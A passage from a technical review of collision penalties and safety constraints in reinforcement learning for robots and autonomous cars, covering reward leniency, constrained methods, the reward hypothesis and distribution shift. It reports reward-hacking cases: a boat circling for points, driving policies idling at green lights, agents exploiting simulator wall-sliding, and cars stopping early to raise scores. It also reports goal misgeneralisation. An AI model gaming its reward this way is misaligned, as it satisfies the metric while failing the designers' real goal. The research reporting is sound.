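Lenient penalties have a reasonable defence. An untrained controller has to crash to learn, and under a realistic penalty it could learn, correctly, that it isn't yet good enough to drive, and so stop moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but answer that the penalty can start small and grow as the controller improves, until it reflects the real harm of a collision.

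In the example with a goal reward of 100, training could start with a penalty of 100, which gives an early policy that crashes 30% of the time an average return of 40. Once the crash rate is safely below 14.3%, the penalty can rise to 600 without making standing still the better option. Because the lower penalty is temporary, the final reward alone determines which policy is best. Starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, for instance one that has learned from human drivers, would also reduce the problem.

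Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule but did not test it. The designer still has to decide how fast the weight should rise and where it should stop. Constrained methods, which a later section covers, adjust the weight automatically.

Another approach is to train with many penalties at once. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, drew the weight C on vehicle collisions at random between 0 and 1 and supplied it to the policy as an input. The penalty was C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in m/s, and the reward for each waypoint was 0.25. With C at 0.5, a collision at 10 m/s cancelled the reward from four waypoints. When C was 0.5 or higher, a collision also ended the drive. The main purpose was to fill the simulator with varied drivers, from reckless to careful. Whoever deploys the policy still has to choose a weight.

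### Later reviews and recent rewards

Two later reviews cover similar ground without repeating the calculation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most papers still added the reward terms together, often without weights. It notes that a fixed collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms. Such a penalty also treats a slow bump and a fast collision with a pedestrian alike. The only method the review found for validating a reward was Knox and colleagues' set of manual checks.

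*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that used CARLA and found that collision penalties were among the most common reward terms, alongside rewards for speed and for staying near the centre of the lane. It records which terms each paper used, but not how the terms were balanced against each other.

The terminal rewards in some recent papers allow a rough version of the check. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) trains a robot to navigate with 2,000 for reaching the goal and −200 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), which trains a car in CARLA, uses 200 and −500. If standing still earned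 nothing and there were no other terms, driving would remain worthwhile up to these crash rates:

| Task | Goal | Collision | Highest crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 2,000 | −200 | 91% |
| Urban driving, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 71% |
| Urban driving, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 63% |
| CARLA driving | 200 | −500 | 29% |

All three rewards also have terms that apply at every step, so the true thresholds will differ. The navigation reward, for example, includes a bonus for being near the goal and a penalty for being near obstacles. Even so, the terminal rewards in these papers are far from a realistic valuation of a crash.

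Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty scaled to severity with a continuous risk term, such as the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a reward that included risk reduced collisions. In the densest traffic, the car still crashed in 38.8% of its runs, compared with 61.9% under a simpler version of the reward.

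A designer can also check for badly balanced rewards before training starts. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the rewards for safety, comfort and progress as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program then searches a model of the car for any sequence of events that violates a stated property, such as that no other reward can make up for safety reward lost in a collision. It returns any such sequence as a counterexample, so the designer can see what to fix.

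### How extra rewards open loopholes

Designers often add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, because a policy learns faster when it gets feedback at every step. Knox and colleagues found such reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. For example, cars earned reward for staying near the lane centre, overtaking or keeping the wheel straight. These rules of thumb are sometimes wrong. One reward penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

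OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known loophole, which a policy found in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game where players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the policy learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although the boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

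DeepMind (2020) points out that the targets acted as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. The boat could collect the same reward any number of times by circling, and a penalty for crashing would have to outweigh all of it. Potential-based shaping would have removed the gain from circling.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a 2021 driving policy, in a newer version of the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and heading with targets calculated by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward at every step. Some policies learned to wait at green lights as well, because the light would soon turn red and they would receive that reward again.

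A hypothetical example shows why a car can get a high reward by never moving. Suppose the light is red 90% of the time and the target speed at red is zero. The car receives a reward of 1 per step when its speed matches the target and 0 when it stands still at green. A car that never moves averages 0.9 per step with no risk of a collision. A car that always matches the target speed gets 1 per step, but only until its first crash. A larger collision penalty makes standing still even more attractive.

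Most of these policies eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but traces of the habit remained. In one case, a fully trained car slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s once it passed. Jaeger and colleagues presume the car was trying to catch the next red light.

### Rewarding only route completion

Jaeger and colleagues responded by removing the hints. In CaRL, the only source of reward is progress along the route:

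r_t = RC_t × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …) − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes during step t, so a whole drive can earn at most 100. The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for poor driving:

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Above the speed limit | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
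| Forecast to collide within one second | 0.5, for the next 500 steps |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or turning | between 1 and 0.5, for the next 500 steps |

For example, a car that drives at 5 m/s along a 1 km route completes 0.05% of it in a 0.1-second step. If the car is 4 km/h over the speed limit and forecast to hit another car, it receives a reward of 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 instead of 0.05.

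Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The final term T is 1 for collisions and red lights, and 0 otherwise. The main penalty for a crash is therefore the loss of the reward the car could have earned in the rest of the episode.

This removes the incentive to stand still, because a parked car earns nothing. Early in training, a policy that drives well for 5% of the route and then crashes gets a return of 5 − 1 = 4. On the 1 km training routes, it beats a parked car if it gets further than 10 m. The punishment also grows as the policy improves, because a good driver loses more future reward by crashing than a bad one does. The effect resembles Knox and colleagues' rising weight, but nobody has to choose a schedule. Since a car can complete each part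 of the route only once, it can't earn reward by going in circles or waiting at lights.

CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' first test because of the same leniency. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49, more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small so that the car would not lose reward for starting to drive.

Discounting weakens the punishment further. CaRL uses a discount factor of 0.99 and makes ten decisions a second, so reward more than about ten seconds ahead counts for little. At the trained car's average speed of 16.4 km/h, with a long stretch of a 1 km route remaining, all future reward has a discounted value of about 4.6. A collision therefore reduces the return by about 5.6, including T, while waiting for one second reduces it by about 0.44. By this rough calculation, the policy with the highest return would run a collision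 risk of up to 8% to save one second.

The factor for forecast collisions makes up for much of this. Halving the reward for 500 steps lowers the total by about 2.3, five times as much as waiting a second does. A shortcut that triggers the forecast therefore loses more reward than it gains, even if the car never collides. The forecast looks only one second ahead and assumes that everyone keeps a constant speed, so it cannot detect every danger.

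### What the scores show

Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with PPO and tested them on 36 routes in CARLA, each 1 to 2 km long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The policies received the true positions of all road users, so perception errors did not affect the results. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The researchers varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the algorithm uses each time it adjusts the network. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the driving score over five training runs.

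| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (shaped) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The shaped reward worked better with the smaller mini-batches, as designers expect from extra hints, but policies trained on it with the larger ones got stuck. On many routes the car didn't drive at all, because a stationary car still earned good rewards for position and heading. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches make the updates less noisy, so the policy is less likely to escape a mediocre solution by chance.

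When each reward is used with its better mini-batch size, the scores are 38 and 34, a difference within the variation between runs. CaRL's advantage is that it still works with large mini-batches, which make it practical to train on much more data. With 300 million steps and a mini-batch of 16,384, its score rose to 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but it trained for only 10 million steps, so the reward accounts for only part of that gap.

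*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains that cars could often raise their driving score by stopping early, before they committed further infractions. If an infraction multiplies the score by 0.65, a car that finishes the route with one infraction scores 65, while a car that stops after 70% of the route with none scores 70. A later version of the benchmark changed the formula to encourage cars to finish.

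### The collisions that remain

CaRL's final policy hit other vehicles at about 15% of Roach's rate, and its rate for pedestrians fell from 0.45 to 0.01. But it hit vehicles twice as often as PDM-Lite, a hand-written, rule-based planner that scored 73. The comparison somewhat favours PDM-Lite because it knows in advance what kind of dangerous situation is coming and drives more slowly, at 12.5 km/h on average.

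Many of CaRL's remaining collisions happened when another car ran a red light and hit CaRL from behind. The benchmark counts these as CaRL's fault. In one example, the policy accelerated to get out of the way, but too slowly. The other common failure was missing a motorway exit, which is not a safety problem.

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL in nuPlan, a simulator based on 15-second scenes of real traffic. There, ending the episode did not deter collisions well enough. A car could finish its route before the scene ended, after which it had nothing left to lose, and the policies drove aggressively to make quick progress. The researchers therefore added a bonus for every step without a terminal event:

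r*_t = (1 − s) · r_t + s · 100/N

Here N is the number of steps in the scene, 150, and s is 0.6. The car earns 0.4 for each step it survives, so even if it has finished its route, it loses 20 by crashing with five seconds left.

With this bonus, CaRL scored 97.4 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault when the other cars followed their recorded movements, and 97.1 when they reacted to it. A rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 98.1 and 97.9. Pedestrians were particularly difficult for CaRL, perhaps because they are small and change direction easily.

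Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version for nuPlan that added separate rewards for speed, comfort and time to collision, in the same proportions as in the benchmark's overall score. With twice as much training, the overall score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in replayed traffic, but the collision score barely changed, at 97.2. This kind of reward had left cars standing still in CARLA. In nuPlan, standing still is less rewarding because the car starts each scene at the speed of the human driver it replaces, and recorded traffic can run into it if it stops.

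*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by quality factors and also uses an explicit penalty. It evaluates driving in 3.2-second segments. If the car collides or leaves the road by more than half a metre, the return for the whole segment is −5, however much progress the car made beforehand.

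## What a fixed penalty can and cannot express

Designers usually look for a collision penalty by trial and error, but a suitable value may not exist. If the aim is to keep the average risk of a collision under a limit, there may be no penalty that makes the desired policy optimal. If the robot must never collide and its actions have predictable results, a large enough penalty does exist, at least in theory.

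### Two routes and a 5% limit

Suppose a robot can take a short route with a return of 10 and a 10% risk of collision, or a long route with a return of 4 and no risk. The designer accepts a collision on at most 5% of trips, so the robot can't always take the short route. The best policy chooses between the routes at random with equal probability. This uses the full 5% allowance and gives an average return of 7, compared with 4 for always taking the long route.

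If a collision penalty P replaces the limit, the short route is worth 10 − 0.1P on average and the long route is worth 4, so the two are equal when P is 60.

| Penalty | Short route | Long route | Half each | Policy with the highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | always short |
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 4 | every mixture ties |
| 70 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | always long |

No penalty makes the half-and-half policy better than the alternatives. At a penalty of exactly 60, it ties with all of them, including the policy that always takes the short route and collides twice as often as the designer accepts.

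This calculation does not use the limit. If the designer lowered the limit to 2%, the best policy would take the short route on 20% of trips and return 5.2, but the switch would still happen at a penalty of 60. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a limit on average cost can require random choices. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that with one limit, the policy never needs to randomise in more than one state. Even that may be hard to defend in autonomous driving, where an operator might have to tell an injured passenger that the car took the riskier road at random.

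Ruling out random choices doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is also a middle route, which returns 6 with a 5% risk. It is now the best single route within the limit, but no fixed penalty makes the agent choose it, because it beats the short route only if the penalty is above 80 and the long route only if the penalty is below 40. If it returned 8 instead, any penalty between 40 and 80 would make it the best choice. A penalty can make the middle route optimal only if that route returns at least as much as a mixture of the other two with the same risk, which here returns 7.

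Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that this problem can affect any weighted sum of an objective and a constraint. Their example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a weight below 1 on sin x, the solution is x = π/2, which violates the limit. With a weight above 1, the solution is x = 0, which keeps sin x far lower than necessary.

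Many robots can vary their speed and clearance continuously, so they often have intermediate policies that training with a penalty can produce. But to know in advance whether a particular robot does, the designer would need to know the best return at each level of risk.

### Changing the weight while the robot works

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some constrained problems, no fixed weights give the same set of best policies as the constrained problem itself. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. If both regions have a lower weight than the central point, the robot spends half its time at that point, the most its moves allow. If one region has the highest weight, the robot stays there permanently.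 If all three weights are equal, every policy ties.

Their remedy is to give the policy the weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ, as an extra input. During training, the policy learns the best behaviour for many values of λ. Once the robot is in use, λ continues to change. For collisions, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − d))

where c is the collision rate since the last update, d is the limit and η is the step size.

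In the two-route example, suppose η is 20 and λ is updated after every trip. A collision raises λ by 20 × (1 − 0.05) = 19, and a trip without one lowers it by 1, so λ tracks how far collisions have exceeded the limit over past trips. The robot takes the short route while λ is below 60. Starting from just below 60, it makes ten short trips on average up to and including a collision, which leaves λ at about 70. It then needs about ten long trips to bring λ back below 60. The robot therefore averages one collision in 20 trips and a return of 7, even though on each trip it follows one of the two policies that are wrong on their own.

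Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability 1, and that the average return comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest difference between cost and limit. The proof assumes that some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit, that B is finite, that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the average cost, and that the robot has learned the best policy for each λ.

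A smaller step size η tightens the guarantee but makes λ rise more slowly from zero. With η at 20, the guaranteed gap is about 9, which is uninformative because the best return is only 7. With η at 0.2, the gap is only 0.09, but the robot would take the short route about 6,000 times before λ reached 60. It would have about 600 collisions on those trips, twice as many as the limit allows. With η at 20, this phase would last about 60 trips, with six collisions. The guarantee applies only over the long run, so the robot can still exceed the limit in a particular week.

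Calvo-Fullana and colleagues required a simulated robot to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no obstacles, so the experiment did not test whether the method prevents collisions.

Another option is to track the cost itself. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost so far in the episode to the policy's input and applies a penalty only once the total exceeds a budget. It divides the penalty by γᵗ to cancel the effect of discounting. Tracking the cost helps when the right action depends on how much of the budget is left. For example, an electric car with a nearly empty battery should choose a different route from one with a full battery.

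Jiang and colleagues prove that the probability of exceeding the budget stays within a limit α if the penalty weight is at least

(R_free − R_strict) / (α · budget)

R_free is the best return without the constraint, and R_strict is the best return when no episode may exceed the budget. For the two routes, with a budget just under one collision, the weight is about (10 − 4) / 0.05 = 120. At that weight the robot always takes the long route, so it meets the 5% limit but gets a return of 4 instead of 7. The theorem guarantees that the policy meets the limit, but not that it gets the best return possible within that limit.

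### When the limit is zero

A hard constraint is simpler in one respect, because it leaves no allowance to divide between routes. It forbids any action that takes the robot out of the viability kernel, whatever the robot does elsewhere. Choosing among the actions that keep the robot inside the kernel is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with a best policy that needs no random choices.

Massiani and colleagues use this to prove that a finite penalty is enough. They assume that

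- the same action in the same state always has the same result
- the reward per step is bounded
- the robot starts inside the viability kernel
- once outside the kernel, it fails within a fixed number of steps, T.

Under these conditions, there is a threshold p* such that if the penalty exceeds p*, every policy with the highest return avoids failure forever. These policies also have the highest return among policies that never fail, so the penalty does not reduce performance.

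The proof compares the robot's returns inside and outside the kernel. A robot that leaves the kernel fails within T steps, so a penalty p lowers its return by at least pγᵀ, while the reward it can collect before failing is bounded. A robot that stays inside never incurs the penalty, so its return does not depend on p. Once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is therefore always worse than staying. Raising p further does no harm in theory, because it does not affect the best safe policy.

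Suppose that the reward is between 0 and 1 at every step, so a safe robot's return is never below 0. Massiani and colleagues' formula then becomes

p* = [ (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + 1/γ ] / γᵀ

The first term in the brackets is the most reward the robot could collect before failing, and the second covers the step on which it leaves the kernel. Dividing by γᵀ offsets the discounting of the penalty.

| Steps to failure (T) | p* at γ = 0.99 | p* at γ = 0.9 |
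|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 50 | 68 | 2,147 |
| 100 | 177 | about 418,000 |

A penalty above these values is always enough, although a smaller one may work too. The first row applies to the robot that brakes from 2 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, because it hits the wall within ten steps of leaving the kernel.

Because the threshold grows exponentially with T, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. For the braking robot, this means applying the penalty when its clearance falls below its stopping distance, before any contact.

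A discount factor closer to 1 usually lowers the threshold, but not always. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, which takes up to five seconds. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per second during a one-second fall, and then breaks. Without discounting, crossing the whole shelf loses 5 and falling gains 1, so the penalty has to exceed 6 for crossing to be the better choice. If a reward one second away counts for 37% of its full value, the threshold falls to 4.4, because most of the loss from crossing comes after the penalty would. If a reward only 0.2 seconds away is discounted that much, the threshold rises to 59.

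Extra reward terms can also raise the minimum failure penalty needed. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay within a range of distances from a planet. When the only reward was for reaching a target state, any failure penalty above zero was enough. With a reward of 1 for being near the target distance at any speed, the failure penalty had to be at least 111, because the satellite could earn this reward even after failure had become unavoidable. With penalties for high speed and for using the thruster, the failure penalty had to be at least 136.

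### Random outcomes and neural networks

Real robots slip and people step in their way, so outcomes are partly random. The smaller the remaining risk of collision, the larger the penalty needed to prevent it. In the earlier example of a gap between two shelves, the necessary penalty was 30 for a collision risk of 2% and 600 for a risk of 0.1%.

*The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies how an AI agent and a human overseer can share control, handles this by assuming a minimum risk. If every unsafe policy has at least a probability η of a violation, and a safe policy loses at most C per step, a penalty above

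C / ((1 − γ)η)

rules out all unsafe policies. With C at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the threshold is 1,000 if η is 1% and 10,000 if it is 0.1%. A robot that can adjust its speed and clearance continuously may be able to make its risk as small as it likes without removing it. In that case there is no minimum, and the result doesn't apply.

*ROSARL* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee for random outcomes. It defines a threshold for the penalty, which is 60 for the two routes. The best policy minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the penalty is above this threshold, but not if it is below. This minimum may still be above zero. It may also be lower than the designer needs, as when the limit is 5% and the robot always takes the long route.

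Neural networks cause a separate problem. The proof by Massiani and colleagues assumes that a penalty can lower the values of states outside the kernel without changing those inside. A network computes all its values from the same weights, so a large penalty for one state can distort its estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for neural network policies.

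Massiani and colleagues also warn that a very large penalty can hinder exploration and make the calculations numerically unstable. They therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although designers can rarely calculate it because they don't know the kernel or T. They cite many working controllers that rely on penalties, including some on real machines, but the theorem does not explain why those controllers are safe.

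### The reward hypothesis

The limits of penalties are relevant to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. If this is true, separate safety constraints are never strictly necessary.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) establishes when the reward hypothesis holds. The paper treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between them, and proves that a reward can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice, and the fifth governs how the ranking changes when an extra step is added to the start of the histories.

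A limit on average risk can violate the axiom of independence, which requires that if A is better than B, mixing each equally with the same third option leaves the order unchanged. With a 5% limit, always taking the long route is better than always taking the short one, because the short route breaks the limit. Mixing each policy equally with the long route reverses this order. The long-route policy is unchanged and returns 4, while the other becomes the half-and-half policy, which meets the limit and returns 7. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in a small constrained problem of their own.

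A strict "never collide" rule violates a different axiom, continuity. If a good outcome is better than a modest one, and a collision is worse than both, continuity requires some gamble between the good outcome and the collision to be as good as the modest outcome. Someone who refuses any risk of a collision prefers the modest outcome to every such gamble. This does no harm when results are predictable, because a robot that can reach the good outcome safely has no need to gamble, but it matters when the good outcome always carries some risk.

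Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis. Someone who regards the axioms as requirements of rationality can conclude that a 5% limit is an incoherent goal, and that the designer should decide how bad a collision is and set the penalty accordingly. Szepesvári instead concludes that the hypothesis is too restrictive for problems with such limits. Engineers often have to meet a limit that someone else has set, whether or not it satisfies the axioms.

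### The case for separate limits

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues that designers should specify safety separately from the task. Safety engineers already do this by identifying hazards and keeping a system away from them. A designer who uses a penalty instead cannot tell before training which weight will give the required level of safety. A fixed weight also does not account for collisions during training, even if the final policy is safe.

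They don't reject the reward hypothesis, which they think implies that cost functions can describe a vast range of things to avoid. But they disagree with adding those costs to the reward at a fixed rate.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties make accountability harder, because halving a penalty can look like routine tuning, while raising the permitted collision rate from 1% to 2% visibly changes a requirement. Knox and colleagues, for example, had to calculate how often a car could crash under published driving rewards before parking would earn more reward than driving.

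Ramirez and colleagues also compared how hard it is to tune a fixed penalty weight and a method that adjusts the weight during training. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of that target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the adjusting method, 15 reached the target. At the target, this method was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight. The task also involved no robot.

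They limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements. Passenger comfort, for instance, is usually a preference, and a penalty suits it well. They also concede that constrained problems can be harder to solve, and that a policy that meets a limit in training may break it in use, although a penalty doesn't prevent that either.

Critics' main objection to constraints is that someone still has to specify them correctly, so they only move the problem of stating what people want. A badly chosen cost function can produce an unsafe policy just as a badly chosen reward can. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human feedback can learn costs too. They also expect a list of prohibitions to be easier to learn than a complete reward and to transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, but a reward for assembling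 one product may be useless for the next.

Ray and colleagues call these expectations conjectures and did not test them. With a separate cost, the designer no longer has to weigh a collision against seconds of travel time, but must still decide what counts as unsafe, for example whether to include near misses or only contact.

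## Failures when the world differs from training

A policy with a well-chosen reward can avoid every obstacle in training and still hit things in use. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The difference may be in the sensor readings, the obstacles, the simulator's physics or the robot's motors and brakes.

### Obstacles the sensors miss

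Glass is a common example. Much of a LiDAR's laser light passes through a window and returns from whatever is behind it, so the glass may be missing from the robot's map (Guo, Lin and colleagues, *GlassGuard*, 2026). LiDAR detects glass reliably only from close by and nearly head-on, according to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026). A policy that steers by the raw distances can also miss the glass. If a glass door stands 1 m away and a wall 6 m away, the sensor may report 6 m, and driving fast is a reasonable response to that reading.

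The drone in *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) used a conventional planner instead of a learned policy. A glass door left a hole in its map, and the planner chose the fastest path, straight through the door. The researchers did not fly that path. Their method has the drone touch a suspected pane to confirm it is there, then plan a way around. This worked, but a 6.58 m flight took 24 seconds. Guo and colleagues' method combines camera images with LiDAR to add panes to the map. It recovered 85% of the glass over 2.1 km of driving in nine buildings, but any pane it misses still looks like open space.

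Cameras can miss thin objects. In a camera with 640 pixels across a 90° view, a 10 mm wire covers one pixel at 3.2 m and less than a pixel beyond that. Stereo cameras measure distance by matching points between two images, and *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) explains that they can fail to represent anything thinner than a pixel. It describes an earlier camera-based drone that completed only 9 of 19 forest flights, mainly because it failed to detect small branches. LiDAR can help. In *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned policy with LiDAR dodged 10 mm wires, which a commercial camera-based drone had failed to avoid in earlier tests.

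An obstacle can also leave the robot's view. For example, a robot with a forward-facing camera might see a post 1 m ahead and 0.5 m to the left. After the robot drives forward 1 m, the post is directly beside it and out of sight. A policy that acts only on the current image may then turn left into the post.

The usual remedy is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from step to step as a memory. But it isn't enough to remember "1 m ahead, 0.5 m left", because the post's position relative to the robot changes with every movement. The remembered position p has to become

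p′ = Rp + t

where R and t account for the robot's rotation and displacement. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, found that standard recurrent networks remember sequences well but perform this update poorly. A modified network that learns the update more easily improved navigation performance by 23.5%. It also did 29.6% better than a policy with an explicit map and 105% better than one that received a stack of past observations. The price is more difficult training: Yang and colleagues needed extra measures to stop the network from settling early on a poor strategy. Memory also does nothing about an obstacle that the robot has never seen.

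### Unfamiliar obstacles

Obstacles may differ from those in training in size, like the wider pillars that Hao's robot arm hit, or in how they move.

The drone policy in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was trained only among stationary obstacles. It avoided a single obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s in all ten real flights, but succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated trials among dense moving obstacles. Most failures occurred when an obstacle approached from a blind spot, so unfamiliar motion was not the only cause.

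Drone racing separates the two causes better. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) gave each drone the relative positions and velocities of all its competitors. Four policies trained together avoided each other almost perfectly because they had settled on compatible racing lines. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, average race completion fell to about 60%. The policies had adapted to particular partners rather than learning to avoid other drones in general.

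As a remedy, Geles and colleagues trained the policy against a varied league of opponents, including older versions of itself and policies from other training methods. Race completion was then about 90% when four copies of the policy raced each other, but it fell to 56% with eight, twice as many drones as in training. The safer policy was only slightly slower, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap compared with 4.93 for a policy that ignored its opponents.

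The league-trained policy also transferred to real drones flying at up to 22 m/s. In three races between four autonomous drones, average completion was 91%. In four races with three autonomous drones against a human champion, the autonomous drones averaged 92% completion, although the policy had never trained with a human pilot. These samples are small, and the drones relied on an external motion-capture system to locate themselves and each other.

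### Avoiding obstacles on the way to the wrong place

The RoboMaster policy that trained on open maps could no longer avoid collisions in a maze. A policy may instead keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

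The reward was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and going right had produced the same return in training. Similarly, a delivery robot trained only on destinations next to doors could learn to head for doors. A collision count would not reveal the mistake, because the robot may reach the wrong place without hitting anything. Langosco and colleagues argue that competently pursuing the wrong goal can be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can reach much worse states.

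Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why the percentage matters. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the true goal and the mistaken one call for different behaviour in 1% of training levels. A policy that always pursues the mistaken goal can then achieve an average return within 0.01 of the best possible. If training stops within 0.02 of the best, as it easily might, the reward does not rule that policy out.

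In one experiment, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. When the training mazes were drawn at random, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of them had the cheese elsewhere. In a second task, 1% was enough to prevent the corresponding error.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the policy's own return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is not in the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. All the regret-based methods they tried solved the first task when only 1% of mazes were of this kind. But the best possible return is hard to estimate, and in a task with keys and chests, one version with poor estimates did worse than training on random levels. These experiments all used games and grid worlds, so they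 show how the failure arises but not how often it affects robots.

### Walls that a robot can slide along

A simulator may also allow things that are impossible in reality. In Habitat, a popular simulator of indoor spaces, a robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it, whereas a real robot's bump sensors would have stopped it. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. The simulator recorded each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line went through the wall, so some recorded paths were shorter than any a real robot could drive.

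To measure the effect, Kadian and colleagues scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and built a replica in the Habitat simulator. They tested nine policies on the same routes in the replica and on a real robot, 810 runs in total, and compared success rates and path efficiency. Path efficiency multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken.

| Agreement between simulation and reality | Sliding on | Sliding off |
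|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

With sliding on, nearly all the policies succeeded close to 100% of the time in simulation, but their real-world success rates varied widely. The policies stayed the same, so the table shows how sliding affected the test results.

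The effect of training with sliding is less clear. Three of the nine policies had trained with it. In simulated homes, their path efficiency fell from 0.56–0.66 to 0.32–0.36 when the researchers turned sliding off. On the real robot, however, they scored 0.58–0.64, while the six policies trained without sliding scored 0.33–0.74. The two groups also trained with different amounts of simulated motor noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding. The tests allowed up to 40 collisions per run, so a run could count as a success even if the robot hit obstacles.

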